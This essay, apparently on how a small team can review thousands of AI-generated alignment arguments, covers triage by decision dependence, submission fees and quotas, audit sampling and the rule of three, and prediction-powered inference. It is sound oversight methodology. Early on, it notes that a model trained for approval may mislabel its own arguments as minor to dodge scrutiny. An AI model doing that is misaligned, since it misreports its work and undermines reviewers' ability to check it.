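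Suppose the decision depends on two claims: that monitoring software would catch the model if it tried to sabotage its work, and that the model has no motive to try. Two separate arguments support the claim about monitoring, so neither is decisive. Only one argument supports the claim about motive, and it uses a definition from an earlier note, so both the argument and the note are decisive. But if both arguments about monitoring assume that the model cannot tell when the software is running, that assumption is decisive too, even if it is only a sentence long.

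A paper depends on an earlier argument if its conclusion wouldn't hold were that argument wrong. Citation counts are a poor substitute for this test, because authors cite background that their conclusions don't need and rely on assumptions without citing anyone.

*L* should include only losses that a review can still prevent. If an experiment will expose the flaw in a month, a review can save at most a month of work. If the developer deploys the model on Friday and cannot take it back, a review that ends the following Monday has no value for that decision. The order of the queue therefore changes as deadlines approach, and the team has to recalculate it.

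An AI system can draft the map of dependencies by listing the earlier claims each argument needs. Somebody other than the author should check the entries closest to the decision, because a system trained to have its work approved may learn to label its arguments as minor if decisive ones get more scrutiny. In the blog post on AI review mentioned earlier, Jessica makes the general point that people can game any automated policy that allocates attention, so its designers should state their assumptions and the incentives they are willing to create.

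### Why polish no longer helps

Editors have long estimated *u* from signs they can see in a minute, such as clear prose and a good command of the literature. These signs were informative as long as careful thinkers found them easier to produce than careless thinkers did.

Suppose a fifth of all arguments are unsound, and that 80% of the sound ones are well written but only 30% of the unsound ones are. Then 47% of the badly written arguments are unsound, compared with 9% of the well-written ones. Reviewers who start with the badly written ones find flaws more than twice as often as they would by choosing at random. If a language model polishes the arguments so that 95% of both kinds are well written, 20% of well-written and badly written arguments alike are unsound, and writing quality no longer helps reviewers choose what to read first.

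The reversal that Achim cites is an even larger change. Among AI-assisted manuscripts, sophisticated writing goes with a lower chance of publication, according to *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025). *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same study found that authors who adopted large language models produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background.

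Distrusting good prose in response would be a mistake. Publication is only a rough guide to soundness, and the reversal may reflect who relies on language models more than what the models do to a paper. Authors could also ask for plainer prose once editors began to penalise ornate writing. In a queue written entirely by AI systems, nearly everything reads well, so reviewers can't treat polish as a sign of either a good argument or a bad one.

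You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model what happens when reviewers rely on such signs because they lack time. Reviewers check a paper properly with probability *q*, and otherwise give it a score equal to its true value plus a random error. The correlation between scores and true value is then

1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*),

where *r* is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of true value. At the 15% coverage of the ten reviewers, with *r* equal to 1, the correlation is 0.76. If the errors have four times the variance of true value, it is 0.51. Raising coverage to 60% would bring these figures to 0.93 and 0.78.

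In the model, authors divide their effort between being right and looking good, and every paper has the same chance, *q*, of a proper check. As *q* falls, authors gain more from looking good, and below a certain value their best choice is to put no effort into being right. That value doesn't depend on how accurate the scores have been so far, so a good reputation doesn't protect a venue. A team that ranks its queue instead keeps *q* high for decisive arguments, but anyone who submits a less decisive one can be fairly sure that nobody will check it. This is one reason to check a few of those at random.

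Some easily checked signs are still useful. Jessica separates integrity checks, which look for problems such as invented citations, from filters that try to measure scientific quality. An argument that cites a nonexistent paper is suspect, but one with genuine citations may still be unsound. A team's own records are probably a better source for *u*. If past reviews found that 30% of an agent's arguments about decision theory were unsound, 30% is a reasonable guess for its next one, however well written it is.

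### How cheap production can reduce verified knowledge

In Achim's model, losing a quality signal can reduce what a review system achieves, even if the editor responds in the best possible way. Researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only its scope, meaning how ambitious it is. The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine work of each scope, aiming to establish as much knowledge as possible with the reviewers' time. Reviewers volunteer more time when they expect an average hour of reviewing to contribute more to science.

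In the simplest version, a good idea yields decisive evidence at a rate inversely proportional to its scope, and a bad idea never does. A good idea with twice the scope therefore needs twice as many reviewer-hours to have the same chance of being confirmed. If a budget of reviewer-hours gives a good idea a 50% chance of being confirmed, doubling the budget raises that chance to 75%.

If the editor could see quality, the best policy would be to equalise the value of the last hour spent reviewing each project, as described above. Because quality is hidden, only the effort an ambitious project takes deters weak researchers from imitating strong ones to get a deeper review. Suppose a deeper review is worth 3 units of effort to a weak researcher, but an ambitious project takes 4 units more than a modest one. The researcher will choose the modest project. If AI reduces the extra effort to 1 unit,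 the researcher gains by imitating.

The editor can respond in two ways, both of which use up reviewer time. The editor can demand greater scope, as described earlier, which gives reviewers more material to check. Or the editor can make the deeper review less attractive by examining ambitious work less closely and modest work more closely, which moves reviewer hours from strong researchers' work to weak researchers' work. Achim proves that, once production takes little enough effort, preserving any fixed advantage for ambitious work would require more reviewer time than any finite supply can provide. Verified knowledge therefore eventually stops growing, and may fall, even if reviewer-hours stay the same.

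Reviewers then make the loss larger by volunteering less time. Suppose easier production reduces verified knowledge by 6% at a fixed number of hours, 10% more hours would produce 5% more knowledge, and the burden of volunteering rises with the square of the hours. By Achim's formula, reviewers withdraw about 4% of their time and the total loss grows to about 8%. The decline can stop if the editor treats all researchers alike instead of trying to separate them. In another version of the model, separating them still saves some reviewer time, and the decline never stops.

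These results depend most on the assumption that the editor can't see a paper's quality. If the editor could, making papers easier to write would never reduce verified knowledge or reviewers' time in the model, and might increase both. Achim also assumes that AI makes papers easier to write but no quicker to review, that reviewers care about their average contribution, and that an hour of review establishes more when the work is better. The number of researchers is fixed, so the loss doesn't come from a flood of submissions, which would be an additional problem. Achim doesn't estimate how easy writing has to become before the decline begins, so we can't tell whether journals have reached that point.

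The model fits a public journal or forum better than a group that runs its own agents. Paid reviewers leave more slowly, if at all, when the average argument becomes less interesting, and an agent may have no private knowledge of how good its argument is. But even in such a group, once any argument can come with forty pages of careful-looking discussion, its length and ambition are no longer evidence that somebody thought hard about it.

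Achim considers several remedies. Faster verification lets reviewers check more work per hour. Achim's examples include automatic checks of code and formal proofs, which are little help with a philosophical premise. Better screening before review helps if it relies on information that authors cannot manipulate, and it becomes more valuable as production gets easier. The scope-based submission fee mentioned earlier replaces the deterrent that was lost when production became easier. In the example above, a fee that is 2 units higher for ambitious projects stops the weak researcher from imitating. A flat fee can keep researchers from submitting at all, but it doesn't change which project they choose because it adds the same amount to both options.

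The most radical remedy is to let researchers buy reviewer time at a market price. Each researcher pays for the hours their project uses, and cheaper production can only increase the total benefit, net of production and review costs. But this requires a contract that rewards careful reviewing, and, as Achim notes, paying by the hour or by the report rewards neither care nor thoroughness.

### Fees and what authors are willing to pay

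To rank arguments well, someone still has to look at each one long enough to estimate its value. At two minutes each, a thousand arguments take 33 of the team's 100 weekly hours. An organiser may therefore want to limit what enters the queue.

Submission fees are common only at the most prestigious journals, at least in economics. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) surveyed 500 economics journals and found that 113 charge a fee, with a median of $143. Among the 50 highest-ranked journals, 68% charge one, compared with 2% of the 50 lowest-ranked.

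Fourie points out that a fee selects papers by how much their authors value the attempt, which need not match how good the papers are. An author pays if the chance of acceptance, multiplied by the benefit of publishing in this journal instead of the next best one, is worth more than the fee and the wait. A young economist who needs one more publication for a permanent job may pay $143 to submit a weak paper. A retired philosopher who has noticed a fatal flaw in a company's safety argument may not bother to submit, because they gain almost nothing from being heard.

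Fees are therefore most likely to exclude sound work whose benefits go to people other than the author, and work by people who can't afford the fee. Waivers help only with affordability. In Fourie's survey, 88 journals reported a waiver for authors in low-income countries.

A fee at one journal may also just move papers elsewhere. Fourie shows that a fee reduces the total demand for reviewers only if authors give up, try fewer journals or choose journals that ask for fewer reports. This displacement matters less to an organiser who only has to protect one team's time.

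### Quotas and authors' rankings of their own work

A quota limits how many papers each person can submit. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) lists several venues that have introduced quotas or fees. ACL Rolling Review, the computational linguistics community's reviewing service, has gone further by tying the number of papers it reviews to the number of reviewers (*ACL sustainable reviewing policy*, 2026).

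| Venue | Limit | Start |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Two submissions a month per submitter | October 2026 |
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* | Three submissions a year per author, with at most two desk rejections | January 2027, after a pilot |
| *The Accounting Review* | Eight first-round submissions per author in 24 months | In force by October 2026 |
| ACL Rolling Review | Each paper must bring a qualified reviewer or chair, or enter a lottery for spare capacity | October 2026 |
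| *California Management Review* | A submission fee, after earlier caps proved insufficient | September 2026 |

Lawford's argument for quotas is that they make authors choose. Suppose an author has *M* papers whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, can submit *K* of them, and ranks them correctly. The average value of the submitted papers is

1 − (*K* + 1) / (2(*M* + 1)).

With two slots, the average is 0.70 if the author has four papers and 0.86 if the author has ten. When papers are easier to produce, reviewers see better ones, because the author has more to choose from. If the author's ranking is no better than chance, the average stays at 0.50, and the quota still saves reviewers' time but does not improve what they read.

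A fee that lets through the same total number of papers as a quota is more flexible, because an author with an unusually good year can pay to submit a third or fourth. In Lawford's model, the fee would be the better policy if it deterred everyone equally, but people differ in how strongly they respond to fees. Suppose half of all authors are twice as sensitive to the fee as the other half, and everyone has eight papers. To cut submissions to an average of two per author, the fee has to be so high that the sensitive half submits nothing. The papers reviewers see then have an average value of 0.75, compared with 0.83 under a quota of two.

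A quota of two submissions a month excludes a productive author's third paper, even if it is sound. In a blog post against arXiv's cap, Avasthi (2026) argues that people who work with AI tools and automated laboratories can now go from one result to the next in days, and that the supply of volunteer moderators determines how much of their science gets recorded. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit, so submitting a risky paper can leave no room for a safe one. At two a month, one submitter would need almost two years to post the 45 potential papers from the Purdue experiment.

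Quotas also don't limit the number of authors. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls arXiv's cap a stopgap and reports that monthly submissions nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. In October, the first month under the cap, they rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap permits that many if at least 21,076 people submit. Co-authors can also take turns as the submitter, as Lawford notes. One month is too little to judge the policy, and submissions might have risen faster without it.

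The rule at ACL Rolling Review addresses this weakness, because each paper has to come with some reviewing capacity. The service introduced the rule after the surge in submissions described earlier, 38% of which came from authors with no available publication record. Newcomers with good ideas and no qualified colleague are most at risk, because their papers have to rely on the lottery. The service plans a mentorship system for people who don't yet qualify as reviewers.

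An organiser can also ask authors to rank their papers, without limiting how many they submit, and read the top choices first. Lawford cites two studies that suggest asking for a ranking rather than a probability of success, because authors can overestimate every paper's chances and still know which is best. In one, authors' rankings of their own papers at a leading machine-learning conference predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. In the other, authors at a computer science conference gave their papers a median 70% chance of acceptance, but the actual rate was about 25%.

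Citations measure influence, though, and an influential argument can be unsound. Authors may also rank first the paper that would most help their careers. Self-ranking is most likely to delay sound work that its author underrates, such as a brief objection written in an afternoon. It provides no information when an author submits only one paper. Asking an agent to rank its own arguments would amount to using AI scores, and the evidence about human authors doesn't show whether those scores are any good.

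### Excluding a whole kind of paper

Moderators can save even more time by refusing a whole category of papers instead of judging each one. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has considered review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Position papers argue for a view, often without new experiments, so the rule could cover many alignment arguments. According to 404 Media, arXiv explained that language models have made papers without new results especially fast and easy to write. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month.

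Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested this reasoning for review articles with two detection methods. Review articles were more likely than other papers to be AI-generated, but other papers are so much more common that they included almost six times as many AI-generated ones. A complete ban on review articles would therefore have removed only about 15% of the AI-generated papers. A ban would also affect some fields much more than others, and the section on computers and society could lose half its papers.

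This rule can exclude any sound argument that comes without a new result and hasn't yet been accepted by a journal. It also moves the reading to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are already overloaded. An alignment argument about a current model may be out of date by the time they accept it.

SocArXiv, an open archive for the social sciences, tried excluding a topic instead. Its director, Cohen (2026), reports that for about three months from November 2025, moderators turned away papers about AI models and theories about the future of AI, though they accepted some empirical research on AI in society case by case. The pause gave them time to write a policy, but it shut out good theoretical work on AI along with the bad. An organiser who reviews alignment arguments can't use this method, because it would exclude the arguments they want to review.

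### Capping what the agents write

A group that runs its own AI system can ask it for fewer arguments, an option journals lack. Most of the proposals by You and colleagues aim to increase the capacity for checking claims, but a cap on arguments reduces the number of claims to check and requires no extra resources to introduce. Nobody seems to have tested how well such caps work.

The cap should be somewhat below what the team can review, because delays grow sharply near full capacity. In the model that Bhargava and colleagues use for journals, if a team can review 150 arguments a week, each argument takes about a quarter of a day on average to get through review when 120 arrive per week, but a full week when 149 arrive. They warn that editors near full capacity come under pressure to spend less time on each paper, which makes their decisions less accurate.

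A cap on the number of arguments may encourage agents to pack several into one document, which would defeat the cap's purpose. Setting the cap in reviewer-hours is safer. At 80% of capacity, the team of ten could accept 80 hours of reading a week, which could be 120 short arguments, or three long papers and a dozen short ones.

Nobody can measure the loss from sound arguments that the agents never write, because there is nothing to sample. The organiser can avoid this by having the agents write all 1,000 arguments, passing on only 120, and keeping the other 880 on file for random checks. If the agents could rank their arguments perfectly, the chosen 120 would have an average value of 0.94 under Lawford's formula. If they choose no better than chance, the average is 0.50, and the team has paid for 880 extra arguments without getting a better selection.

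The organiser can instead use the map of dependencies to request arguments only about claims that an upcoming decision relies on. This raises the average *L* of the arguments submitted, but it also excludes objections that nobody thought to ask for, including any that show the team is working on the wrong question. Reserving 20 of the 120 places for topics the agents choose would leave some room for such objections.

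## Checking a random sample instead of everything

If agents write 1,000 arguments a week and pass on only 120, about 5,000 unread arguments accumulate in six weeks. An organiser can use an audit sample, a randomly chosen set that people review in depth, to estimate how many are unsound. The estimate's precision depends mostly on the size of the sample, so 300 reviews give almost as precise an estimate for 50,000 arguments as for 5,000. The audit can't identify the unsound arguments that nobody read.

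### The rule of three

Suppose a share *u* of the arguments is unsound and reviewers notice every flaw. The probability that *n* randomly chosen arguments are all sound is then (1 − *u*)ⁿ. To find the largest *u* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *u*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *u*, ln(1 − *u*) is approximately −*u*, so *u* is about 3 / *n*, a result known as the rule of three. If the true share were higher than *u*, fewer than one audit in 20 would be clean.

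In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can say that the risk of death is probably below 1%, but not that the operation is safe.

The same goes for arguments. If reviewers carefully review 300 of the 5,000 and find no serious flaws, up to 1% of the total, or 50 arguments, may still have one. At 40 minutes per argument, the audit takes 200 reviewer-hours, or two weeks for the team of ten. Reviewing all 5,000 would take 33 weeks.

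This assumes that reviewers never miss a flaw. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends first asking how thoroughly anyone looked for events when a report finds none. If reviewers recognise only a fraction *d* of the unsound arguments they check, the bound becomes 3 / (*n* × *d*).

| Arguments reviewed, no flaw found | Reviewer-hours | Upper bound if reviewers notice every flaw | Upper bound if they notice 60% |
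|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 5% (250 of 5,000) | 8.3% (417) |
| 300 | 200 | 1% (50) | 1.7% (83) |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 0.1% (5) | 0.17% (8) |

Making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many hours. The rule slightly overstates the work in the last row because it treats the batch as unlimited. Ruling out five unsound arguments in a batch of exactly 5,000 would take about 2,250 clean reviews, which is still 1,500 hours.

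The detection rate is uncertain. If a team plants errors in 20 arguments and reviewers find 12, the best estimate is 0.6, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.81. At 0.36, the bound for 300 clean reviews rises to 2.8%, or 139 arguments. Planting more errors may therefore improve the bound with less work than enlarging the sample.

The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if reviewers find one flaw and 6.3 if they find two. Finding one unsound argument in a sample of 300 therefore raises the bound from 1% to 1.6%, assuming reviewers miss no flaws.

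Audits are much quicker when flaws are common. If a fifth of the arguments are unsound and reviewers notice 60% of those, the chance that 25 in a row look sound is 4%. An organiser would almost certainly know within 17 reviewer-hours that the batch has a problem.

An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% bounds, chosen to be cautious, can backfire when people reuse them in later calculations. For example, using the 1% bound as the probability that an unread argument is unsound would probably overstate the risk when deciding what to review next. If every error rate was equally plausible before the audit, the expected rate after 300 clean reviews is only 0.33%, or 17 arguments. Another common starting assumption gives about half that. The error rates of earlier batches are a better starting point.

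These calculations hold only if the sample is random. Someone should draw it with a random number generator after the arguments are final, so that no author, human or AI, can know in advance which ones people will read. The team also has to decide what counts as unsound before the review starts, because otherwise it may be tempted to call an inconvenient flaw minor.

### When reviewers reject sound arguments

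A sample of 300 is unlikely to come back with no reported flaws, even if every argument is sound. Reviewers who wrongly reject 5% of sound arguments would reject about 15 of the 300. The team therefore needs a second stage in which other people check whether each reported flaw is real. Having two separate groups discuss each of the 15 would add roughly 40 to 70 reviewer-hours to the original 200. These groups may also dismiss some real flaws, so the detection rate in the formula has to cover both stages.

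When many arguments are unsound, the team can correct the total instead of checking every rejection. Let *R* be the share of the sample that reviewers reject and *f* the share of sound arguments that they wrongly reject. The rejected arguments consist of unsound ones that reviewers caught and sound ones that they misjudged:

*R* = *u* × *d* + (1 − *u*) × *f*.

Solving for the share that is unsound gives

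*u* = (*R* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

The Rogan-Gladen correction, from epidemiology, can be used to estimate the share of unsound arguments from the share reviewers reject and their error rates. If reviewers reject 15% of the sample, catch 60% of unsound arguments and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones, the estimate is (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or about 18%. Correcting only for missed flaws would give 25%.

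Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that grade answers. In their example, a model accepts 90% of correct answers but also 30% of incorrect ones. Its raw scores are too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are correct, and too low when more are. The researchers estimate both error rates from answers that people have also graded. In one of their cases, narrowing the final interval to ten percentage points takes about 200 human grades, even if the model grades an unlimited number of answers.

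The correction also magnifies uncertainty. With 300 reviews, a rejection rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 4 points. Dividing by 0.55 widens that to about 7 points, before counting any doubt about *d* and *f*. If *d* could be between 0.5 and 0.8 and *f* between 0.02 and 0.08, a 15% rejection rate could mean that anywhere from 10% to 27% of the arguments are unsound. Error rates may also differ between kinds of argument. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimator that accounts for an AI judge's error rates and can treat groups of outputs separately when the judge is more reliable on some than on others.

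Lee and colleagues treat the human verdict as correct, which is reasonable for arithmetic. For conceptual arguments, the team has to measure *d* on planted errors and *f* on arguments that people already regard as sound. Both sets are probably easier to judge than the agents' arguments, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Reading more of what matters

A simple random sample of 300 from 5,000 would include only about three of the 50 most important arguments. Even if the sample contained no unsound arguments, the full set could still contain 50, and these could in principle be the 50 most important. In a stratified sample, the organiser groups the arguments by importance, estimated as in the previous section, and draws a separate sample from each group.

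The table shows one way to spend the same 200 reviewer-hours, assuming for now that reviewers notice every flaw and find none.

| Group | Arguments | Work wasted by each unsound argument | Reviewed | Unsound arguments that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 50 | 1,000 hours | 50 | 0 |
| Useful | 950 | 20 hours | 150 | 19 |
| Minor | 4,000 | 2 hours | 100 | 120 |

More unsound arguments may remain than after the simple sample, but they would waste far less time. Those in the useful group could waste up to 380 hours and those in the minor group up to 240, whereas 50 unsound decisive arguments would waste 50,000.

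Adding the two limits to get 620 hours is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds goes well beyond the intended 5% level. If both groups were at their limits, the chance of finding no flaw in either sample would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The correct 95% bound on the combined loss is 380 hours.

With a detection rate of 0.6, the decisive group becomes the main worry again. If three of its arguments were unsound, reviewers would have a 6% chance (0.4³) of missing all three. Three undetected flaws would waste 3,000 hours, several times the bound for the other two groups combined. Once a team has read every decisive argument, it should therefore use any extra hours to reread them more deeply rather than enlarge the other samples.

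Financial auditors face a similar problem, because one false invoice can be worth more than a thousand others. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) estimate what fraction of a company's recorded money is misstated, giving larger transactions a higher chance of selection. An organiser can likewise give an argument a higher chance of selection when more hours of work depend on it.

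In the example, 77,000 hours of work depend on the 5,000 arguments. Suppose the organiser draws 300 times with replacement, and each argument's chance of being drawn is proportional to the hours that depend on it. The draws will include about 150 different arguments, including nearly all the decisive ones, and reading these 150 will take 100 reviewer-hours. If none has a flaw and reviewers miss nothing, the rule of three implies that at most 1% of the work, or 770 hours, depends on unsound arguments.

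Complete certainty would take far more time. Shekhar and colleagues note that an auditor who wants it should start with the largest transactions and stop once the remainder falls below the tolerated share. To guarantee the same 770 hours this way, reviewers would have to read 4,615 of the 5,000 arguments, which would take over 3,000 hours.

### Stopping early

An audit can stop before it reaches its planned size if the result is already clear. Suppose the team has decided to return a batch to the agents after the third confirmed flaw. If a fifth of the arguments are unsound and reviewers notice 60% of those, they will find the third flaw after 25 arguments on average, which takes 17 hours instead of 200.

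Stopping early because the results look good is riskier. A team that recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every review and stops as soon as it likes the answer will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each recalculation is another chance to get a favourable result by luck. Shekhar and colleagues avoid this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have a 95% probability of all containing the true value, so the auditor can stop at any point without raising the error rate above 5%.

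An auditor can use imaginary bets to test whether 5% of the arguments could be unsound. The auditor starts with $1 and bets that each new argument will be sound, at odds that would be fair if 5% were unsound. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, so if the auditor reaches $20, the rate of unsound arguments is probably below 5%.

An auditor who stakes all the money on each argument multiplies it by 1 / 0.95 every time the argument is sound, and reaches $20 after 59 sound arguments, close to the 60 given by the rule of three. But a single unsound argument loses everything. An auditor who stakes only half each time needs 116 sound arguments to reach $20 if there are no flaws, but a flawed argument only halves the money, and 27 more sound ones make up for it. Staking half is usually better, since even good batches of philosophical arguments probably contain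 a few flaws.

Shekhar and colleagues also let auditors use scores from an AI system. They point out that nobody knows in advance how accurate such a system will be on a new company's records or in a new period. Their method therefore narrows the intervals when the scores are informative and learns to ignore them when they aren't.

### Combining cheap ratings with deliberated ones

An organiser can cheaply get an AI judge to rate all 5,000 arguments, but its ratings may be systematically too high or too low. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human verdicts to estimate this bias and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientific data such as predicted protein structures, building on older techniques from survey sampling.

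Let *C* be the cheap rating of an argument and *V* the verdict after deliberation, with 1 for unsound and 0 for sound. The estimated share of unsound arguments is

average of *C* over the unread arguments − average of (*C* − *V*) over the reviewed arguments.

Suppose reviewers deliberate on 200 randomly chosen arguments and reject 30, or 15%. The AI judge rejects 16 of the 200, or 8%, including 12 that the reviewers also reject. On the 4,800 unread arguments, it rejects 10%. The judge's rejection rate in the sample is 7 points below the reviewers', so the estimate for the unread arguments is 10% + 7% = 17%. The estimate is higher than the reviewers' 15% because, judging by the AI's rejections, the sample happened to contain slightly fewer suspicious arguments than the rest of the batch.

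Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate the margin of error by adding the variance of (*C* − *V*) divided by the number of reviewed arguments to the variance of *C* divided by the number of unread ones, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96. In the example, this gives 4.6 points, compared with 4.9 for the human verdicts alone, an improvement hardly worth the trouble. A later version of the method weights the AI ratings by how well they correlate with the human verdicts. With the best weight, about 0.63 here, the estimate is 16.3% and the margin falls to 4.3 points. Human reviewers alone would have to read about 260 arguments to get the same margin, so the AI ratings save roughly 40 reviewer-hours.

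Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that when unread items greatly outnumber reviewed ones, the share of human ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between the metric's scores and human scores. The correlation in the example is 0.5, so the saving is about a quarter. A correlation of 0.3 would save only 9%, and halving the human work would require a correlation of about 0.7.

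Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of machine translations, comparing pairs of translation systems. For one AI judge, intervals based only on its scores were very narrow but contained the true difference between systems just 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Adding a few human ratings raised that rate to close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than human ratings alone would give. Even a judge whose scores tend to fall when people's scores rise can help, because the method can give its scores a negative weight.

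The method can make an estimate worse than the human labels alone when the human sample is small. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that, for normally distributed data, the AI labels help only if their correlation with the human labels is at least 1 / √(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of human labels. This minimum is 0.07 with 200 reviews and 0.25 with 18. Gao and colleagues also found that the standard significance test can give too many false positives in small samples, and they recommend a permutation test instead.

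An organiser can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to calculate in advance how many human reviews are needed, based on how accurate the automated ratings are. An organiser who treats those ratings as human verdicts will plan too small a sample.

The basic method also assumes that the team did not train the AI judge on the verdicts used to measure its bias. Otherwise the judge looks more accurate on the reviewed arguments than it is on the rest. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a remedy for teams with too few verdicts to set some aside for training. The team divides the reviewed arguments into several parts and rates each part with a model trained on the verdicts from the others.

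Prediction-powered inference adds little when flaws are so rare that a sample contains none. All the human verdicts are then the same, so a team cannot measure how well the automated ratings track them. A team trying to show that fewer than 1% of its arguments are unsound still needs about 300 human reviews that find no flaws.

### Predicting slow judgements from fast ones

Quick human ratings could also supplement a small number of careful ones. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues had the more ambitious aim of using many fast judgements and only a few slow ones to predict what a particular person would conclude after careful thought.

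Volunteers did two tasks. In the first, they made rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, and could revise it during another minute and again during a further three minutes. In the second, they judged whether statements by American politicians were true, with 30 seconds for the first answer and several more minutes for online research. More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgements.

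Evans and colleagues then hid some of the slow judgements and tested how well several algorithms could predict them. The table shows the average squared error of the best algorithm in each case, where lower is better.

| Task | All slow judgements available for training | Slow judgements kept for 3% of cases | Always predicting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimates | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| Political statements | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.137 |

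When few slow judgements were available, the best algorithm reduced the error by 19% for the estimates and 7% for the political statements. Evans and colleagues considered their dataset a poor test of the idea. People's slow answers were only slightly more accurate than their fast ones, so there was little change to predict. Differences between participants were hard to distinguish from noise, and with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms had little chance to learn which questions were difficult.

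In a third task, which was closer to reviewing research, participants rated how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work, but too few people volunteered. Ought, the research group that ran the study with Oxford, lists the data collection app as discontinued on its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*. It also connects the work to distillation, which means training a fast system to imitate slow human judgements.

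Current language models understand questions far better than the algorithms of 2018, so the third obstacle is probably much smaller now. The first may remain. In TASTE, researchers had six minutes alone with a proposal and then a short discussion, so there was little difference in time between fast and slow judgments. A useful dataset would need the same people to judge an argument after five minutes and again after a day.

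An audit needs only the average judgement, so it doesn't have to predict individual ones. But fast human ratings still take reviewer time. If a fast reading takes six minutes and deliberation takes 40, standard survey theory implies that adding fast readings is worthwhile only if their correlation with the deliberated verdict is above about 0.67. Even at a correlation of 0.8, they reduce total reviewer time by only 17%. An AI rating takes no reviewer time, so it is worth adding at a much lower correlation.

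### Forecasting an evaluator's verdict

Around 2019 and 2020, a group of forecasting researchers tried paying people to predict an expert's conclusions. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes how Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking claims in non-fiction books, chose ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation was more favourable to industry than continental Europe's.

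Van Nostrand first spent three minutes on each claim and recorded how likely she thought it was to be true. Nineteen forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. She spent six hours in total researching only eight of the ten claims, chosen at random. The forecasters didn't know which ones she would research, so they had a reason to work on all of them. They earned more if they beat the group's average forecast.

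The average forecast was much closer to Van Nostrand's final views than her own initial three-minute estimates were. It scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to something that then happens, while her initial estimates scored about as badly as giving it a 5% chance. Paid crowdworkers in a later round did no better than her initial estimates, though they didn't know who the evaluator was and spent less effort.

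There are several reasons to be careful with this result. The organisers call it an exploration rather than an experiment, and they added the crowdworkers only after seeing the first results. Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' evidence, with their opinions and probabilities removed, before reaching her verdicts, so the forecasters may have influenced the conclusions they were trying to predict. She later researched two of the claims for three more hours each and reread her notes on the others after a week. Her verdicts stayed consistent, but this isn't evidence that they were right.

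Asking all 19 forecasters about a claim also cost an estimated 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, not counting the organisers' time. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts, which would have cost about 13% as much as asking Van Nostrand if all forecasters cost the same. But the first forecaster on most questions was also one of the best, so two ordinary forecasters would probably do worse.

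This design is attractive because an evaluator can judge ten claims while forecasters predict verdicts on a hundred. But the organisers acknowledge that rewards have to grow with the number of claims. If the evaluator judges one argument in 20, the reward for each judged argument has to be 20 times as large for forecasters to earn the same on average.

Suppose two forecasters each earn an average of $10 per argument for 1,000 arguments, and a panel deliberates on 50 of them at $100 each. The total is $25,000, a quarter of the cost of deliberating on all 1,000. But at $150 an hour, $10 pays for only four minutes, barely more than Van Nostrand spent on her poor initial estimates. Nobody has shown that forecasters can predict verdicts on philosophical arguments that quickly. The experiment also didn't test the low sampling rates that would make the method cheap, because it evaluated 80% of its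 claims.

If the 50 arguments are a random sample, the organiser can treat the forecasts as low-effort ratings and correct their average with prediction-powered inference. The forecasts then only need to match the panel's verdicts closely enough to be worth collecting.

### One rare flaw in a decisive argument

If reviewers check a random sample of 300 of the 5,000 arguments, any particular argument has a 6% chance of being included. If they catch a flaw 60% of the time when they check a flawed argument, their chance of finding the flaw in a particular one is 3.6%. So if a decision to deploy a model depends on one argument, an audit that finds no flaws is almost no evidence that the decision is safe.

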